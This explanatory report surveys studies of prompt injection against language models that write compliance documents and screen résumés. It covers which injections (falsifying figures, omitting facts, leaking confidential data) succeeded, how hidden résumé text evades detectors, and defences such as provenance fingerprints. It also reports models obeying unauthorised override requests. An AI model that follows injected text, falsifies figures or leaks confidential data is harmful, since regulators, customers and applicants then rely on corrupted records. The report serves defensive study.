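Some manufacturers and suppliers now use language models to turn technical records into documents for regulators and customers. In the Purdue University study *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested what happens when the source material contains injected instructions. Five models turned synthetic source documents into six kinds of output, including hazard summaries, quality-control reports and customs classifications. The injected instructions were meant to make the model ignore part of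 its task, omit information, falsify information, break the required format or leak something confidential.

Of 3,000 injections, 1,953 succeeded (65.1%).

| Model | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10.7% |

The overall rate is a poor guide to current systems, because three of the five models are small, old open-weight ones and each counts as much as Claude. The rate also includes trials in which the injected text arrived with the user's request. When the text was in the source document, 57.0% of injections succeeded. The paper first calls the Claude model Claude 4.6 Sonnet but calls it Claude Sonnet 5 in the results, so it isn't clear which version did so well.

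Attempts to make Claude falsify information succeeded in 45% of trials, far above its average, while the other four types of attack succeeded in 5% or fewer. If each type had the same number of trials, falsification caused about 54 of Claude's 64 failures. With GPT-4o, falsification succeeded every time. Watson and colleagues suggest that a request to change a fact looks like ordinary work, since people often ask models to correct figures. A request to abandon the task is easier to recognise as an attack.

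Software scored the outputs by searching for text that would appear if an injection had worked, which may have counted some good responses as failures. In one procurement document, Claude reported that the source contained an attempt to change the quoted price, and used the real total of $11,040. A simple search for the false price could find it in that warning. A warning can also do damage, as when Claude flagged a confidential reference number in another document as out of place and repeated the number in its note.

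None of the models' outputs went to a verifier, so the study measures how often injected text corrupts the writing, not how often a corrupted document gets past a check. A verifier with a clean copy of the source would have a good chance of catching a changed price, but one that read the same altered document might also treat the injected text as a correction.

### Hidden text in real résumés

Applicants sometimes hide text in a résumé file so that a human reader can't see it but software still extracts it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, looked for such text in 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment-software company. Their detector flagged 2,030, or about 1%.

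Few of these applicants were giving orders to a model, although the title suggests that they were. In more than 90% of the flagged résumés, the hidden text contained only facts, such as lists of skills, work experience, certificates or requirements copied from the job advertisement. The published percentages imply that about 140 contained hidden instructions, or roughly one résumé in 1,400.

Applicants also hid facts in their résumés before employers used language models for screening. In the dataset that goes back to 2019, 0.6% to 0.8% of résumés had hidden content in each half-year through 2023. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. The early applicants were probably targeting software that searched for keywords. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they didn't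 test either explanation.

A hidden qualification may be true, since an applicant might hide real skills just to match more searches. The researchers couldn't check the claims because hireEZ had removed names and contact details. They also had no data on who got interviews, so they couldn't tell whether hidden text helps.

Employers' estimates vary more widely. According to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), the hiring platform Greenhouse estimated that 1% of résumés contain a trick, while the staffing company ManpowerGroup found hidden text in about 10% of those it scanned with AI. ManpowerGroup's Max Leaming told The Independent that the share among all résumés was probably in the single digits. The companies may be counting different things, since hidden text can be left over from a template.

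### How well the detectors worked

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors. The Hybrid Cascade Detector (HCD) uses fixed rules to find text that a reader probably couldn't see, then uses a language model to check whether each excerpt looks like an attempt to influence screening. The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer (VDA) uses a model to compare images of the pages with the extracted text and identify what is missing from the images. The researchers ran both detectors on 62,029 of the résumés and checked samples of the results by hand.

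| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| HCD only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| VDA only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From these samples, the researchers estimate that 86.1% of HCD's flags and 92.7% of VDA's were correct. HCD wrongly flagged decorative text and watermark fragments as manipulation, while VDA sometimes flagged plainly visible text as hidden. VDA also cost about 134 times as much per résumé, so the full survey used HCD. If HCD was equally accurate throughout the survey, it correctly identified hidden content in about 0.9% of all the résumés.

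The number of résumés with injected content that the detectors missed is much less certain. None turned up in a sample of 100 unflagged résumés, but a sample that small can't rule out a true rate of up to about 3%. In a group of 61,151, that would be around 1,800 résumés, more than twice as many as the two detectors correctly found.

General-purpose detectors of prompt injection did badly. On a test set of 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had hidden content, PromptArmor caught 7 and PromptGuard caught 5. DataSentinel caught 87, but it flagged more than 9,000 résumés. The comparison favours HCD and VDA, since both had already flagged all 100 positive cases. The poor results still make sense, because most of these tools look for instructions, and a hidden list of skills reads like the rest of a résumé.

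### Comparing visible and extracted text

HCD and VDA use the difference between what a person sees and what software extracts. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) applies the same idea more narrowly. It first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble instructions to a model. It then makes an image of the part of the page where each passage should appear, reads the image with optical character recognition (OCR), and compares the two texts. If words from the suspicious passage are missing from the image, the tool reports them as hidden.

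Starting with suspicious passages saves time and prevents many false alarms. A paper about prompt injection may quote several instructions, but they are visible, so PhantomLint should ignore them. It flagged 3 of the 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, and all three were false alarms (0.092%). Two occurred because OCR misread letters from other alphabets, and the third because a passage was in very small print.

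That rate is excellent, but it doesn't mean that a flag is usually right. Every flag in this collection was wrong, because hidden instructions were rare or absent. Murray didn't check the unflagged papers by hand, so the test can't show how many papers with hidden instructions the tool missed.

In another test, PhantomLint flagged all 113 real documents in Murray's collection that contained hidden instructions, and none of 6 documents in which the instructions were visible. Murray had found most of these documents by searching the web for phrases typical of such instructions, and PhantomLint detects suspicious passages by their similarity to a list of typical phrases. The perfect score is therefore only weak evidence that PhantomLint would detect instructions in unfamiliar wording.

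PhantomLint compares text with the page only when the text resembles an instruction. It isn't designed to catch hidden facts, such as an accounting certificate. For this reason, it would miss over 90% of the résumés that HCD flagged. An employer who cares about false credentials needs a tool that compares all the text with the page.

One defence against injected content is to give the model only what a person would see. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) finds that processing images of the pages is the strongest defence against hidden text in PDFs, provided the system does this for every document and not only short ones. The existing filters tested in the paper removed only some kinds of hidden text. But image processing is expensive, and Li estimates that for Office documents it costs roughly a hundred times as much as extracting text.

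Li's faster alternative, Prism, uses the file's formatting to work out what Word, Excel or PowerPoint would display, and passes only that to the model. This takes about half a millisecond per document. When the formatting rules don't determine what a reader would see, Prism has several programs display the document and compares the results.

None of these methods detects a false statement that is visible on the page. If "CPA licence" appears in ordinary black type in Adler's altered notes, the page and the extracted text will match.

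### Treating sources as data

A system can also label text for the model as evidence or instruction. In *Can AI Judge You?*, a November 2026 audit of hiring systems, Roy, Majumdar and Deb tested this on four open-weight models that screened synthetic résumés containing injected instructions. They compared unprotected résumés with four protected forms, all of which included a warning that the résumé was evidence and never a source of instructions. In addition to the warning, one form put markers at the résumé's start and end, another replaced every space with a special character, and a third encoded the whole text.

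Such separation reduced compliance with the injected instructions from about 96% to below 6%. Those figures don't describe every model, since only three of the four often complied without protection. With GPT-OSS-120B, the warning alone prevented all observed compliance. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro complied far less when the warning came with the special character between words, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept complying under the same protection. An employer would therefore have to test the exact model and marking it plans to use.

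A good defence shouldn't block legitimate instructions. Roy and colleagues also tested requests from staff to override the screening rules. When the system received only the hiring rule, the models obeyed unauthorised requests 65% of the time. Telling the models which users had permission reduced this to 6%, and also marking the request as user text reduced it to about 1%. With both protections, three of the four models still obeyed every request from an authorised administrator.

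The audit then examined the reasons the models gave. In 2,191 comparisons, the model's ordinary decision was the opposite of what the attacker wanted. The attack reversed the decision in 93 of them, and every reversal came with a new problem in the justification, such as marking a missing qualification as met. Such problems appeared in only 8 of the other 2,098 comparisons (0.4%).

A useful second check could compare each stated reason with the résumé and hold back any decision whose reasons lack support. But it would miss an applicant who injected a false licence instead of an instruction, because the résumé would then support "holds a CPA licence" as a reason for an undeserved interview. The audit tested only injected instructions, and its attackers didn't adapt to the defences.

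Marking text as data may never be completely reliable. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which a database executes text that a user typed into a form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by making the database treat that text strictly as data. A language model has no boundary between data and instructions, because it processes its whole prompt as one sequence and predicts what comes next. David C therefore advises developers to limit the harm a model can do if an injection succeeds, and warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase.

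Fixed software can provide some of those limits. A model that reads applicants' résumés shouldn't also be able to edit the source records or mark a licence as verified. If only the program that queries the licensing board can set the "verified" field, an instruction in a résumé can't change that field, even if it misleads the model. David C also recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs so that someone can investigate afterwards.

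### Recording where evidence came from

The agency needs a record of what Adler's notes contained when they arrived, because treating the altered notes as data won't reveal the alteration. *PAGR* (2026), a design for retrieval systems, proposes storing six things with each piece of evidence: the source's identity, the location of the passage, a digital fingerprint, the extracted text, the time and whoever or whatever validated it. The fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the text. Changing "12 staff" to "120 staff" would produce a different code, so comparing it with the stored one would reveal the change.

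The fingerprint is useful only if the agency makes it before anyone alters the notes and stores it where that person can't replace it. Like a digital signature, it can show that the text is unchanged but not that it is true.

A list of cited sources also doesn't show everything that influenced a text. *ProvenAI* (2026) observes that passages an answer doesn't cite can still influence it, even when every retrieved document is authentic and every citation is genuine. An investigator therefore needs to know everything the model received, including uncited passages.

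### Requiring independent origins

A checker with several sources can look for disagreement among them, which matters because poisoned evidence can mislead automatic fact-checkers. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), describes research that has shown this.

Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, measured the related effect on models that write long answers from retrieved passages. They replaced half or all of the passages with versions containing errors. Their defence, MIRAGE, compares sentences from different passages, notes which ones support or contradict each other, and removes those that conflict with the rest. If too many conflicts remain, or the sentences left come from too few websites, it discards the evidence and has the model answer from memory. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's average scores out of 100 on a measure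 that rewards both accuracy and completeness.

| Evidence | Without MIRAGE | With MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Half the passages altered | 53.9 | 83.4 |
| All the passages altered | 39.9 | 78.0 |

The model scored 75.9 with no retrieved evidence, so bad evidence was much worse than none. When every passage was altered, MIRAGE helped mainly by ignoring the passages. That works for subjects the model learned about in training, but it wouldn't help with Ruth Adler, because the model learned nothing about her.

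Eletter and colleagues assume that true statements tend to agree and false ones to contradict each other, so false statements that agree would look like corroboration. Their test probably suited this assumption, because a model rewrote the passages individually and its errors were unlikely to match.

Agreement between sources is better evidence if they have separate origins. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) uses a strict definition, under which two pieces of evidence are independent only if each can be traced back to at least one acceptable original source and they share no original sources. Suppose a profile on the agency's website was based on Adler's altered notes, and a conference programme copied the profile. The notes, profile and programme would then count as one source for "120 staff", and the former employer's payroll records would count as another.

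Models don't apply this test reliably on their own. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave 12 models 100 sets of five pages about fictional subjects. In each set, the pages' claims all ultimately relied on one weak source, such as an anonymous guess. Seven models presented between 29% and 96% of these claims as established, while the other five did so for 0% to 5%. Those five still accepted 79% to 100% of similar claims backed by independent primary records, so they weren't simply refusing everything.

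Some of the good results depended on the wording of the original source. In another test, every page had the same neutral style, and only the citations showed whether the pages shared an origin. In that test, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus responded very differently to one origin than to two. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, which had almost perfect scores in the main test, accepted most of the claims with a shared origin.

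A model that can identify evidence of weak origin may still not apply that ability. When asked directly, GPT-4o correctly identified 97 of the 100 weak-origin cases. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers called the claim established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary reduced that number to 3. Jiao and colleagues therefore recommend judging the origin of evidence once and explicitly passing on the verdict. With a correct verdict attached, four cheaper models accepted none of 400 weak-origin claims and all 384 well-supported ones.

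Real evidence is rarely labeled correctly as new or copied, because many pages don't cite their sources. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes the two possible mistakes, which are counting the same evidence twice by treating a copy as a new observation and discarding evidence by treating a new observation as a copy. Even independent sources may not know the facts. If two strangers each guess the size of Adler's payroll, neither guess belongs in her biography. An official register is a better second source because its operator has its own records, which an applicant can't edit.

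### Referring conflicts to a person

When two sources disagree, software can report the conflict but often can't tell which source is right. A majority vote would favour the false number if the altered notes had been copied twice. Watson and colleagues recommend comparing several trusted sources and having people review the output carefully. The reviewer needs to see the conflicting passages with their dates and sources, and must be able to stop the document from going out.

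The version of a file the reviewer sees also matters. Li considers the risk greatest when one person inspects a document and another acts on a model's reading of it. A recruiter who opens a résumé in the usual way won't see hidden text, so the software should show the extracted text beside the page and highlight the differences.

A person should also check the flagged document before an employer punishes anyone. One recruiter quoted by The Star finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the candidate each time. If software did this automatically, it would reject some people for a watermark or a decorative heading. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 cases in which HCD flagged a résumé and VDA didn't, and 40 were false alarms.

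Human review has not solved the problem in practice. Wei and colleagues list checking systems that combine human judgement with auditable records among the field's open challenges. If the altered notes are the agency's only evidence about Adler's payroll, every check against them will pass. The reviewer will then see no conflict to resolve, and will find out about the change only by asking Adler or her former employer.
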